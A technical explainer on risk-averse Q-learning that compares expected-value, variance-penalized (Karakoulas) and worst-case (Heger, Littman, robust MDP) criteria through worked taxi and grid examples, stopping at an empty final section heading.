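# Risk-averse Q-learning: weighing expected value against sampling variance, and how this differs from minimax control

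## Q-learning, limited data and three ways to rank actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, is one of its most studied algorithms. The agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is and, once it has learned enough, takes the action with the highest estimate. In risk-averse Q-learning, the agent ranks actions differently, giving up some expected reward for protection against bad results or errors in its own estimates. One version, Matthias Heger's minimax Q-learning of 1994, ranks each action by its worst possible return. In another, Karakoulas (2013), in *Probabilistic Exploration in Planning while Learning*, first published in 1995, subtracts a variance term from each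 action's expected value.

### The Q-learning update

In a simple example, an agent controls a taxi and must decide where to wait for passengers. The state is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the district where the taxi stands. An action is one of the agent's options, such as waiting at the railway station or driving to the airport. The reward is the number the agent receives after acting, here the fare. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a fare of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. If the chances of each next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov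 decision process, or MDP.

A controller that knew all those probabilities could calculate the best policy without driving anywhere. Q-learning is for an agent that does not know them. After each action a in state s, the agent observes a reward r and a new state s′, and changes a single entry in its table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the entry moves toward the target. The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted current estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose the entry for waiting at the station is 20. The taxi waits there, earns a fare of 8 and ends up in a suburb where the two available actions have estimates of 15 and 10. With γ at 0.9, the target is 8 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5. With α at 0.2, the new entry is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 21.5 = 20.3.

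Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this procedure converges to the Q-values of the best policy with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent stores its values in a table, and it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each table entry must also sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets this requirement, but a constant rate does not.

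### Estimates from a few observations

The proof holds in the limit of infinitely many observations, which no agent reaches. Suppose the taxi has waited at the station four times and earned 7, 7, 7 and 19, ignoring for now where each passenger took it. The sample mean is 10. The sample variance is the sum of the squared distances from that mean divided by n − 1, so (9 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 3 = 36, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 6. The standard deviation describes how much single fares differ. The standard error of the mean describes how far the sample mean itself may be off, and is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, here 6 / √4 = 3. A true mean fare of 7 or 13 would be compatible with these four trips. Halving the standard error takes four times as many observations.

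These formulas apply exactly to Q-learning in one simple case, when no further state follows the reward and the learning rate is 1/n, because the table entry is then the sample mean. With a constant rate of 0.2, recent fares always weigh heavily, so the entry keeps fluctuating about as much as an average of nine observations would. When further states follow, the target includes other estimates with their own errors, so the standard error of the observed rewards covers only part of the total error.

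A standard error is also an estimate, and a poor one when data are scarce. If the taxi had stopped after three trips, its fares would have been 7, 7 and 7, and the sample variance and standard error would both have been 0, as if the mean fare were known exactly. Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, describe the same problem in estimating how often an action leads to a given next state. The usual formula for the standard error of an observed frequency p after n tries is √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)). If the taxi reaches the suburb in two tries out of two, p is 1 and the formula gives 0, although an event with a true probability of one half happens twice in a row a quarter of the time. They instead use a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution over the possible probabilities and updates it with each observation. With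 two possible next states and a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely, two successes out of two give an estimate of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Without this correction, a method that penalises uncertainty could give no penalty to an action with hardly any data.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Errors in individual estimates don't cancel out when an agent chooses the highest estimate. If two actions both have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each estimate averages 0. The higher of the two equals their average plus half the distance between them. Their average is 0 on average, and the distance between them averages 2/√π, about 1.13, so the higher estimate averages about 0.56. An agent that uses it as the value of the chosen action therefore overestimates that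 value by about 0.56 on average.

The excess is proportional to the standard error. If both standard errors are 3, as with the four station fares, the excess is about 1.7. It also grows with the number of actions. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for the general case, which comes to 0.85 standard errors for three actions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

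Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* by Smith and Winkler (2006). They measured the expected disappointment, the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value, for three options whose estimation errors have standard deviation 1. A simulation error affected most of the original figures, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The expected disappointment is 0.85 when the three options are equal and 0.54 when their true values lie 1 apart. When they lie 2 apart, it falls to 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time. The bias is therefore largest when the options are close in value and the choice matters least. This is somewhat reassuring for a single decision, but it assumes that the agent knows all its options equally well.

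Ranking actions by their estimated values is riskier when some actions have less data than others. Suppose one action is known to be worth exactly 0.5, while another is worth 0 and its estimate has a standard error of 1. The worse action will have the higher estimate 31% of the time, and its estimate will average 1.14 in those cases. Sixteen times as much data would cut the standard error to 0.25 and the rate of wrong choices to about 2%. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate before comparing them would cut the rate from 31% to 7% without new data. But this penalty hurts if the poorly known action is the better one. If that action were worth 1, the agent would choose it 69% of the time without the penalty and only 31% of the time with it. Whether to use a penalty therefore depends on how often poorly known actions turn out to be bad and how harmful a mistake would be.

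In Q-learning the problem affects more than the final choice, because the update itself takes a maximum. If the highest estimate in the next state is too high, the excess enters the target and then the estimates of earlier actions. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* demonstrates this with a simulated game of roulette. The gambler can place any of 170 bets or walk away with nothing. Nearly every one-dollar bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and after each bet the gambler faces the same choice again. Since the gambler can then walk away, the true Q-value of such a bet is −$0.053. After 100,000 rounds, each updating every action once, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that declines more slowly, the values were about $9.60, still far too high. The target for every bet included 0.95 times the highest of the 171 current estimates,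 so a lucky streak on one bet raised the estimates of all the others.

Van Hasselt's solution keeps two tables and trains them on separate experience. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so an overestimate that gets an action picked doesn't also inflate the value used for it. In roulette, the estimates converged much faster than Q-learning's. However, the method can underestimate values, and on average its estimate of the best action's value never exceeds the true one. It also still ranks actions only by estimated expected value, regardless of how much data supports each estimate.

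Whether overestimation hurts depends on the environment. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues built a small test in which the agent either stops with a reward of 0 or moves to a second state with eight actions, which all give the same small average reward with large random variation. When that average was +0.1, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest and van Hasselt's method settled on an inferior one. When it was −0.1, van Hasselt's method was fastest. Overestimation had drawn the agent towards the noisy second state, which helps when that state is worth visiting. An agent that lowers its estimates for actions it knows little about has the opposite problem, because it may never gather the data that would correct them.

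### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

So far, "uncertainty" has covered two things that call for different responses. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) separates them using the example of an automated taxi choosing a route. At the start of the day, the taxi does not know which roads are busy. This is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, which means not knowing the true probabilities and rewards. The taxi can reduce it by driving around. Traffic lights, however, will sometimes be red and sometimes green no matter how long the taxi has been in service. They cause outcome variance, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread of returns that comes from chance in the environment. More data improve the estimate of that spread but do not reduce it.

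The more random a process is, the more model uncertainty remains after a given number of observations. Hans and Udluft note that one observation of a deterministic transition is enough to learn it fully, provided the agent already knows that it is deterministic. For example, an agent that has collected three fares of 7 at a station can be sure the next will be 7 only if it knows the station has a fixed tariff. Otherwise, it may just not have met a passenger who is going further.

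The station fares also show why a risk-averse method has to specify which variance it uses. The sample variance of 36 estimates the variance of outcomes and will stay near 36 if the estimate was good. The squared standard error is 36/n, which is 9 after four trips and 0.01 after 3,600. A penalty based on the standard error therefore fades as the agent learns, and the agent eventually acts as if it were risk-neutral. A penalty based on the spread of fares remains, so the agent will keep preferring a steady fare to a slightly higher but erratic one even when it knows both fully.

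### Three criteria

With these distinctions in place, an agent that has to choose can rank its actions in three ways:

- by expected value, the average return (a risk-neutral agent does this);
- by expected value minus a variance penalty, an amount proportional to the action's variance or standard deviation;
- by worst case, the lowest return that the action could produce.

Expected value and worst case both come from decision theory that is much older than Q-learning. The variance penalty has roots in the economics of risk aversion, and it is the only one of the three criteria that requires someone to decide how heavily variance should count. Ranking by worst case requires neither that weight nor probabilities, only a list of possible outcomes, which a learning agent seldom has. For example, the lowest fare in the taxi's records is 7, but the lowest possible fare may be well below that.

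## Heger's minimax Q-learning and worst-case robust control

An expected value is an average over many attempts. An agent that makes only one attempt, or can't recover from a bad result, may never receive that average. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expected value is therefore an unreliable and sometimes treacherous basis for decisions. Decision theorists had proposed many alternatives, but most reinforcement learning researchers had not looked at them. Heger chose the worst-case criterion, which he called minimax. He gave dynamic programming algorithms that compute a minimax policy from a known model, and Q̂-learning, a counterpart to Watkins's Q-learning for an agent without a model.

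### An estimate that can only fall

Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives Heger's update in terms of rewards:

Q(s, a) := min{ Q(s, a), r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) }

The sign := means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. The second term in the braces is the ordinary Q-learning target, and the agent keeps the lower of this target and the old entry. The agent assumes that it will choose its later actions well, and is pessimistic only about chance.

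Heger worked with costs, which reverse every sign:

Q(s, a) := max{ Q(s, a), c + γ × min Q(s′, a′) }

Here c is the cost just paid. The agent remembers the highest cost and picks the action that minimises it, hence "minimax".

Suppose a taxi driver's evening shift has two trips. The driver takes one passenger from the station to a suburb for a fare of 7 or 19, then picks up a last passenger there for 2 or 10. With γ = 0.9, a shift is worth at most 19 + 0.9 × 10 = 28, so both table entries can safely start at 30.

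| Trip | Fare | Target | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Station | 19 | 19 + 0.9 × 30 = 46 | 30 | 30 |
| 2. Suburb | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 3. Station | 7 | 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16 | 30 | 16 |
| 4. Suburb | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 5. Station | 19 | 19 + 0.9 × 2 = 20.8 | 16 | 16 |

The true worst-case return from the station is 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 8.8. The entry is still at 16 because the table does not store the earlier fare of 7, so it cannot combine that fare with the suburb's new, lower value. The entry will drop to 8.8 the next time a station passenger pays 7, and stay there. If three in four station passengers pay 7 and the two suburb fares are equally likely, ordinary Q-learning would instead approach the expected return, 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4.

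The entries have to start too high because the update never raises them. If they had started at 0, every target in the example would have been positive and every entry would have stayed at 0, leaving the agent unable to tell its actions apart. A safe starting value is the highest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 200 if no fare exceeds 20.

Q̂-learning also needs no learning rate. Ordinary Q-learning uses one to average targets that vary by chance. Q̂-learning takes a minimum, which requires no averaging, so observing the same bad outcome again adds no information.

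### When the values converge

For a finite number of states, actions and outcomes, the convergence argument is short. If every entry starts at or above its true worst-case value, no target can be below the true value, because each target combines a reward that can occur with entries that are at or above their own true values. The entries therefore never fall below their true values, and since they also never rise, each must approach a limit.

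Let D be the largest amount by which any of these limits exceeds the true value. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and every possible outcome keeps occurring, then so does the outcome that determines the true value. In the limit, the target computed from that outcome is too high by at most γD. So D cannot exceed γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be 0. Littman and Szepesvári later proved convergence for generalised Markov decision processes, a wider class that includes expected-value problems, worst-case problems and two-player games.

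The condition that every outcome keeps occurring is hard to meet in practice. An agent that tries an action 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of one in a million. Until it does, the action's entry reflects only the worst outcome so far, and the agent may treat a dangerous action as safe. Q̂-learning's estimates are most optimistic for the actions the agent has tried least. This encourages exploration, since untried actions keep their high starting values, but the agent usually has to experience a disastrous outcome before it can learn to avoid it.

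### Behaviour without probabilities

Once a Q̂-learning agent has experienced the worst outcome of an action, the probability of that outcome no longer affects the action's learned value. Suppose an action ends the task with a reward of either 10 or −100. The expected value is −45 if the bad result has a chance of one half, and about 9.9999 if it has a chance of one in a million. Q̂-learning gives the action a value of −100 in both cases, so the agent would choose a certain loss of 99 instead. A variance penalty such as Karakoulas's, by contrast, depends on how often each outcome occurs.

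The update also can't raise an entry that is too low. If a faulty sensor once records −100 when the true reward was 10, the entry stays at −100. The same happens if the danger was real but someone has since removed it. Ordinary Q-learning with a constant learning rate would gradually reduce the effect of either event.

In an exercise from Tosatto's slides, an agent crosses a grid of 20 by 10 squares, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for falling off a cliff along the bottom, which ends the episode. Now suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a rare gust of wind can blow the agent off the cliff from the squares beside it. A worst-case agent will take any detour to avoid those squares, because even walking forever gives a discounted return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, whereas a fall after five steps gives about −63.

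If the only path to the goal runs along the edge, the minimax agent will never take it, because pacing back and forth forever has a worst-case return of −10, which is better than any return that includes a fall. A risk-neutral agent that could reach the goal in 20 steps, for a return of −8.8 without a fall, would take the path if the gust were rare enough.

A different problem appears if the wind can replace the agent's chosen move with a push one square towards the cliff, anywhere on the grid. Away from the walls, every action then has the same worst case, a series of gusts that carries the agent over the edge. The minimax criterion therefore doesn't favour walking away from the cliff, although doing so would make a fall much less likely.

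Critics of the worst-case criterion object to this sort of behaviour. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the criterion as "typically too restrictive", and Tosatto calls Q̂-learning too pessimistic. This criticism is convincing when the agent can estimate probabilities and its operators could occasionally tolerate the worst outcome. It is weaker when a single failure would be unacceptable and a safe alternative gives up little expected reward. Even then, Q̂-learning protects only against failures that the agent has already experienced.

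### The cost of imperfect values

The convergence argument assumes a table with an entry for every state and action. Most real problems have too many states for that, so the agent approximates the values, for example with a neural network, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. It then matters how much performance the agent loses by acting on slightly wrong values.

For expected values, *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* presents a guarantee that small errors cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* state the bound in a standard form. If the estimated value of every state is within ε of its true optimal value, and the agent always takes the action that looks best one step ahead, it loses at most

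2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with the optimal policy. With γ at 0.9, this is 18 times the error, and with γ at 0.99 it is 198 times. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended this line of work to worst-case problems, found new results for expected-value problems and showed how the two are related.

The same bound applies to the worst case because if each number in a list changes by at most ε, neither the average nor the minimum can change by more than ε. An error of at most ε in the next state's value can therefore make an action look better or worse by at most γε. The chosen action may look better than it is by γε and the best action may look worse by γε, so a single choice loses at most 2γε. Adding up the discounted losses from all choices gives 2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound. In the minimax version, the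 loss is in worst-case return.

Such a bound is useful when all errors are small, but an agent that has not yet seen a rare disaster may have a very large error in one state. If its estimate for that state is 10 and the true worst case is −100, ε is at least 110. With γ at 0.9, the guarantee then allows a loss of 1,980, which makes it almost useless in a problem where the worst single reward is −100.

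### Three meanings of "minimax"

Heger's algorithm takes the minimum over chance outcomes. Two other approaches use the term "minimax" or the same worst-case idea, but one takes the minimum over an opponent's actions and the other over possible models of the environment. They can lead to quite different decisions.

Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* introduced minimax-Q, an algorithm for two players with exactly opposed goals. Its table has an entry Q(s, a, o) for each combination of state s, agent's action a and opponent's action o. The agent's policy in a state is a set of probabilities for its own actions. After each move, the algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the probabilities that give the highest expected value against the opponent's most damaging reply. It still averages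 over chance events in the game itself.

Littman uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why an agent may need to choose at random. The game also shows how the three approaches differ. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

- Judged by the worst outcome of chance, as in Heger's criterion, every policy is worth −1, because any throw can lose.
- Judged by an opponent's best reply, as in minimax-Q, a player who always throws rock is worth −1, but one who throws each shape a third of the time is worth 0.
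- Judged by the worst model in a set, the answer depends on the set. Suppose the opponent throws rock between 40% and 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. Paper then wins at least 40% of the time and loses at most 30%, so it is worth at least 0.1.

Choosing actions at random does not improve the result under Heger's criterion. A random policy's worst outcome is the worst outcome of any action it might pick, so always taking the action with the best worst outcome does at least as well. Randomizing can help against an opponent who moves at the same time, because that opponent can exploit any fixed choice.

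Littman tested this difference in a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two players choose moves at the same time, and the computer carries them out in random order. A player loses the ball by running into the other. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. One policy in each pair trained against a random opponent, and the other against a copy of the same learning algorithm. All four then won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent.

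The harder test was to freeze each policy and train a new challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of these games. The Q-learning policies won none, largely because Q-learning produces fixed choices and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence. A fully trained minimax-Q policy should break even, so a million steps were not enough for it to converge.

The minimax-Q policies, trained to guard against the strongest opponent, did not get the best result against a weaker one. They won 48.1% and 53.7% of their games against a policy Littman wrote by hand, while one Q-learning policy won 76.3% and the other only 26.1%. Littman attributed the 76.3% to luck, because that policy had learned a perfect defence against this opponent.

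### The worst model in a set

A robust MDP takes the third approach. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities, but it has a set of models that might be true, and it judges each policy by its expected return under the worst of them. Chance within each model still counts at its probability. The value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × lowest average of V(s′) over all models in the set ]

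This equation is easy to solve if the uncertainty is independent for each state-action pair. The worst transition probabilities for one pair then do not restrict those for another, so the minimum can be computed separately for each pair. Researchers call such an uncertainty set "SA-rectangular", after states and actions.

Independence simplifies the calculation but can make the worst-case estimate too pessimistic. Suppose a taxi route has two stretches that each take 10 minutes, or 20 in heavy traffic, and only one of them can be congested at a time. The route then takes at most 30 minutes. A model set that treats the stretches independently also includes the impossible case in which both are congested, so the agent plans for 40 minutes and may reject the route.

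One way to define the set is to list a finite number of candidate models, as *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) does. This suits problems where data are scarce and several explanations are plausible. A taxi company, for example, might have one model for dry days and another for rainy days. According to the paper, a policy trained on a wrong or outdated model may perform poorly even when the real environment differs only moderately from that model.

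Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, start from one reference model and include every model within a distance δ (delta) of it. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If an event has probability p in the reference model and q in an alternative, the divergence is

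q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A larger δ allows models in which bad events are more likely. The table below shows this for the earlier choice between rewards of 10 and −100, using three reference probabilities of the bad result.

| Reference chance of −100 | Expected value | Worst model, δ = 0.01 | Worst model, δ = 1 | Worst outcome (Heger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −45.0 | −52.8 | −100 | −100 |
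| 1 in 100 | 8.9 | 7.0 | −29.3 | −100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 9.8 | −0.5 | −100 |

With a small δ, the three actions have very different values, as they should. With δ at 1, a bad result with a reference chance of one in a million has a chance of about 9.5% under the worst model. Once δ reaches 4.6 for a reference chance of one in a hundred, or 13.8 for one in a million, the bad result is certain under the worst model and the robust value equals Heger's. Heger's criterion is therefore the extreme case of a robust MDP in which the outcomes that can occur may have any probabilities.

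### Can more data make the agent less cautious?

Defenders of worst-case methods can answer the charge of excessive conservatism by noting that the designer chooses the model set and can make it smaller. The set can also shrink as data accumulate. If 20 of 40 suburb passengers paid 10 and the others paid 2, a set that extends two standard errors from the observed frequency allows a probability of 10 as low as 0.34, which gives a worst expected fare of 4.7. If 200 of 400 paid 10, the lowest probability is 0.45 and the worst expected fare is 5.6. Both sets are centred on an expected fare of 6, and the robust value moves towards 6 with more observations, while Heger's value stays at 2 regardless of the number of passengers.

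In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues proved a result of this kind for deterministic environments. Their agent knows a limited number of observed transitions and how quickly rewards and next states can change as the current state changes. It looks for the sequence of actions with the highest worst-case return across all environments that fit this information. This is hard to solve exactly, so the algorithm maximises a lower bound on that return.

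The algorithm computes the bound by joining observed transitions into an imagined path. It subtracts a penalty proportional to any gap between the end of one transition and the start of the next. Suppose a two-step path has rewards of 5 and 4, with gaps of 0.1 before the first transition and 0.2 before the second. If rewards and next states change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the penalty rate is 2 for the first gap, which can affect both rewards, and 1 for the second. The guaranteed return is 5 − 0.2 + 4 − 0.2 = 8.6. If denser data halved the gaps and the rewards stayed the same, it would be 8.8.

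Fonteneau and colleagues showed that the difference between the guaranteed and the true return of an action sequence is at most a constant times the largest gap in the data. Once that gap is small enough, the algorithm chooses an optimal sequence. They tested it on a robot that has to get around a puddle, using one dataset that covered the whole area and another that left out the transitions with heavy penalties. They report that the algorithm can be more cautious than methods that fill gaps by assuming they resemble nearby data. Their environments are deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from missing data, and caution can disappear completely once the gaps are small enough.

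These results address the criticism only for model uncertainty. A model set that shrinks to the true model eventually stops protecting against the bad luck that worried Heger, as does a penalty based on the standard error. If the set shrinks too quickly, it may also exclude the true model, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

In other cases, the set should not shrink as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues want a policy that still works if the environment changes between training and use. More training data give a better estimate of the training environment but little information about how much the later one will differ, so δ has to be chosen on some other basis. In their simulations, a policy from ordinary Q-learning could perform poorly after a limited but unfavourable change.

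Earlier bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a robust policy grew without limit as δ approached 0, even though the robust problem then becomes an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues' main result is a bound that does not depend on δ when δ is small enough, so a little robustness need not require vastly more data than none. However, the bound grows with the inverse cube of the smallest non-zero probability in the reference model, so making the rarest possible outcome ten times rarer makes the bound a thousand times larger. This is only an upper bound, and the actual requirement may be much lower, but it suggests that rare disasters remain a difficulty for robust Q-learning as well.

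## Karakoulas's robust Q-learning and its risk parameter

In a paper presented at the 1995 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Karakoulas described a method he called robust Q-learning. The agent draws random samples from a model with unknown parts and penalizes policies whose sampled results vary widely. A robust MDP also starts from a partly unknown model, but the designer chooses a set of possible models and the agent plans for the worst of them. Most of the paper is about exploration, particularly how many samples an agent needs before it can trust a comparison between two policies. The risk penalty is part of the learning algorithm Karakoulas used to test his answer.

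### The score and the price of variance

An ordinary Q-learning agent takes an action and observes one next state. Karakoulas also gives the agent a simulator, a set of equations that compute the next state from the present state, the action, random noise and some unknown parameters. By trying many values for these parameters, the agent gets a sample of possible next states for the same action. Each sampled state has its own value, q. The Q-value is the mean of these q-values, and S² is their sample variance.

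The agent then ranks its options by

score = φ × mean − (1 − φ) × variance

where φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1. Karakoulas derived this score from a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, which describes someone whose dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how rich they are. The standard function of this kind is exponential. It values an uncertain return X at −(1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−λX), and a larger λ means more aversion. Gosavi, Das and Murray, in *Beyond Exponential Utility Functions*, show that for small λ this is approximately the mean minus λ/2 times the variance.

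Dividing the score by φ gives the same form:

mean − [(1 − φ)/φ] × variance

In a single decision, dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The ratio (1 − φ)/φ is therefore the expected reward needed to offset one unit of variance. It is 9 at φ = 0.1, 1 at φ = 0.5 and 1/9 at φ = 0.9. Karakoulas calls φ the risk-aversion parameter, which is misleading because a higher φ means less aversion. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the more usual form, the mean minus λ times the variance, in which a larger λ means more aversion.

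The four station fares of 7, 7, 7 and 19 have a mean of 10 and a sample variance of 36. At φ = 0.9 the agent deducts 36/9 = 4, so the station is worth as much as a guaranteed fare of 6. The effect of φ depends on the scale of the rewards, so its value means little without that scale. If the taxi company recorded the same fares in cents, the mean would be 1,000 and the variance 360,000, and the deduction at the same φ would be 40,000 cents, a hundred times larger in real terms. To keep the agent's behaviour the same, the company would have to raise φ to about 0.9989.

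### One update

Karakoulas applies the score twice in each update, once to the immediate reward and once to the value of the next state:

R̃ = φ × mean reward − (1 − φ) × variance of the reward

Ṽ = the highest value of φ × mean q − (1 − φ) × variance of q among the candidate policies

new q = old q + β × P × (R̃ + γṼ − old q)

Here β is the learning rate and P is the probability of the sampled state, which the agent estimates from the sample with Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent has drawn four equally likely states, so P is 0.25. Suppose also that β is 0.4, γ is 0.988, φ is 0.5 and the old q is 6. The agent has two candidate policies, A and B.

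| | Sampled values | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Next state, policy A | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| Next state, policy B | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 11 | 6.67 | 2.17 |

Policy A supplies the next-state value because it has the higher score, even though policy B has the higher mean. The target is 2.67 + 0.988 × 4.67 = 7.28, and the new entry is 6 + 0.1 × 1.28 = 6.13. A risk-neutral agent would have used a target of 6 + 0.988 × 11 = 16.87. Variance explains only a small part of this difference. If every variance in the table were 0, the target would be only 8.43, because φ halves the means.

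The states and actions in this method can be real numbers, so a table can't hold an entry for each one. Instead, the agent groups similar states into clusters, separately for each policy, and looks up a new state's value in the matching cluster.

### How many samples are enough

With real-valued actions there are infinitely many policies, and the agent cannot score them all. Karakoulas uses hill climbing. The agent starts from one policy, makes small changes to it, moves to the best of the resulting neighbours and repeats. Since each score comes from random samples, a neighbour may look best only by luck. To limit this risk, he borrowed a two-stage procedure that Dudewicz and Dalal had published in 1975 for picking the population with the highest mean when the variances are unknown:

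1. Draw a first batch of n₀ observations of each neighbour's score. Each observation summarises N simulated states.
2. Compute the standard deviation S of the observations in that batch.
3. Set the total number of observations to (S × h/ε)², rounded up, or to n₀ + 1 if that is larger.
4. Draw the remaining observations, compute a weighted average for each neighbour and move to the one with the highest average.

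The constant ε (epsilon) is the smallest difference in score that matters, and h comes from published tables. If the best neighbour beats the second best by at least ε, the procedure picks it with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the error rate the designer allows. The search stops when the procedure selects the same policy twice in a row. The agent has then probably found a local optimum, meaning no nearby policy is clearly better, although a very different one might be.

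If h is 3 and ε is 1, the agent needs 36 observations when a neighbour's first batch has a standard deviation of 2, and 324 when it is 6. At N = 50, these come to 1,800 and 16,200 simulated states, and halving ε would quadruple both. A simulator can supply that many, but a taxi on real streets could not.

This procedure partly solves the problem that an agent which penalises uncertainty may never try actions it knows little about. Karakoulas compares his search with an algorithm by Leslie Kaelbling, which avoids the problem by picking the action whose confidence interval for reward has the highest upper bound. This favours untried actions. Karakoulas's agent instead gives a noisy candidate more simulated samples before judging it, and applies the risk penalty to the result. The extra samples reduce only the uncertainty that simulation can resolve, and don't correct errors in the simulator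 itself.

The guarantee of 1 − δ also assumes that the observed scores follow a normal distribution. Karakoulas states that they do, but this is only approximately true. The score includes a sample variance, whose distribution is skewed even when the underlying values are normal, and more skewed when extreme values are common. With N = 50 and few extreme values, the error is probably small.

### The control experiment

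Karakoulas tested the search on a control problem from economics, which he stripped of its economic labels. The state consists of three numbers, and the agent controls one action a:

- new x₁ = κx₁ + (1 − κ)x₃
- new x₂ = (1 − ϑ)x₂ + ϑζa
- new x₃ = new x₁ + υ × new x₂

The agent is given only ranges for the four parameters: 0.6 to 0.9 for κ, 0.1 to 0.4 for ϑ, 0.4 to 0.6 for ζ, and 1.5 to 2.5 for υ. All three state variables start at 0, a shock then hits x₁, and the agent has to bring the system back to 0. Without action the shock would never fade, because x₃ copies x₁ and the next x₁ is an average of the two. In every period the agent incurs a penalty of 5 × (x₂² + x₃²).

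An action of size 1 changes x₃ in the same period by ϑζυ, which can be anything from 0.06 to 0.6. The agent therefore has to choose the size of its action when the strength of the system's response can vary by a factor of ten. Its policies all have the form a = c × x₁, so it has to learn a good value for c.

Karakoulas set φ to 0.5 and the discount factor to 0.988, and ran robust Q-learning for 30 periods with each of two exploration methods. The first was the statistical search, with N = 50, δ = 0.04 and a starting value of c = 0. The second was a common simple rule that picks the best policy so far with probability 0.9 and another at random otherwise. For this rule he prepared a list of 271 values of c between −2.4 and 0.3. Both methods arrived at a = −0.69x₁, the policy that David Kemball-Cook had found with control theory in 1993. The statistical search reached it about three times faster,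 measured by either the policy or its average reward.

The result supports the exploration method, but the comparison has limitations. Karakoulas does not report how many times he repeated the runs. He measures speed within the 30 periods and gives no count of simulated states, although the statistical search may use thousands of them for a single comparison. The two methods also searched different sets of policies, and a method that moves in small steps from 0 may reach −0.69 sooner than one that draws from a wide list.

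The experiment provides almost no evidence about risk. Karakoulas never varied φ, so there is no risk-neutral run to compare with, and he did not run Heger's algorithm. He doesn't say whether Kemball-Cook's solution penalised variance. If it did not, the variance penalty made no visible difference to the policy.

### Which variance the score penalises

Karakoulas contrasts his method with Heger's minimax criterion, which he describes as the most risk-averse strategy. He presents φ as a way to trade off variance against expected value, allowing many degrees of caution. He says his criterion considers only "the variance of q-values due to sampling error".

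The printed equations don't support that description. The S² in the next-state value is the variance of individual q-values across the sampled states, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If the true variance is 36 and φ = 0.5, the penalty is about 18 for any large sample. With the same φ, a penalty on the squared standard error would be 0.36 with 50 states and 0.0036 with 5,000.

The algorithm penalises risk using the spread of values, but it uses sampling error to plan exploration. The search computes how much repeated estimates of the same score differ, and uses this to decide how many more observations to draw.

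In the experiment, that spread comes from the four unknown parameters. If the real system's parameters are fixed, the spread is model uncertainty. An agent could reduce it by ruling out values that don't fit its observations, and the penalty would fade with experience. If the real system draws new parameters every period, the spread is outcome variance and should remain. The simulations draw from the same ranges in all 30 periods, so the penalty remains in either case. Robust Q-learning as Karakoulas ran it therefore never becomes risk-neutral, and is closer to guarding against bad luck, which was Heger's concern, than to correcting for scarce data.

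### Testing the score against four axioms

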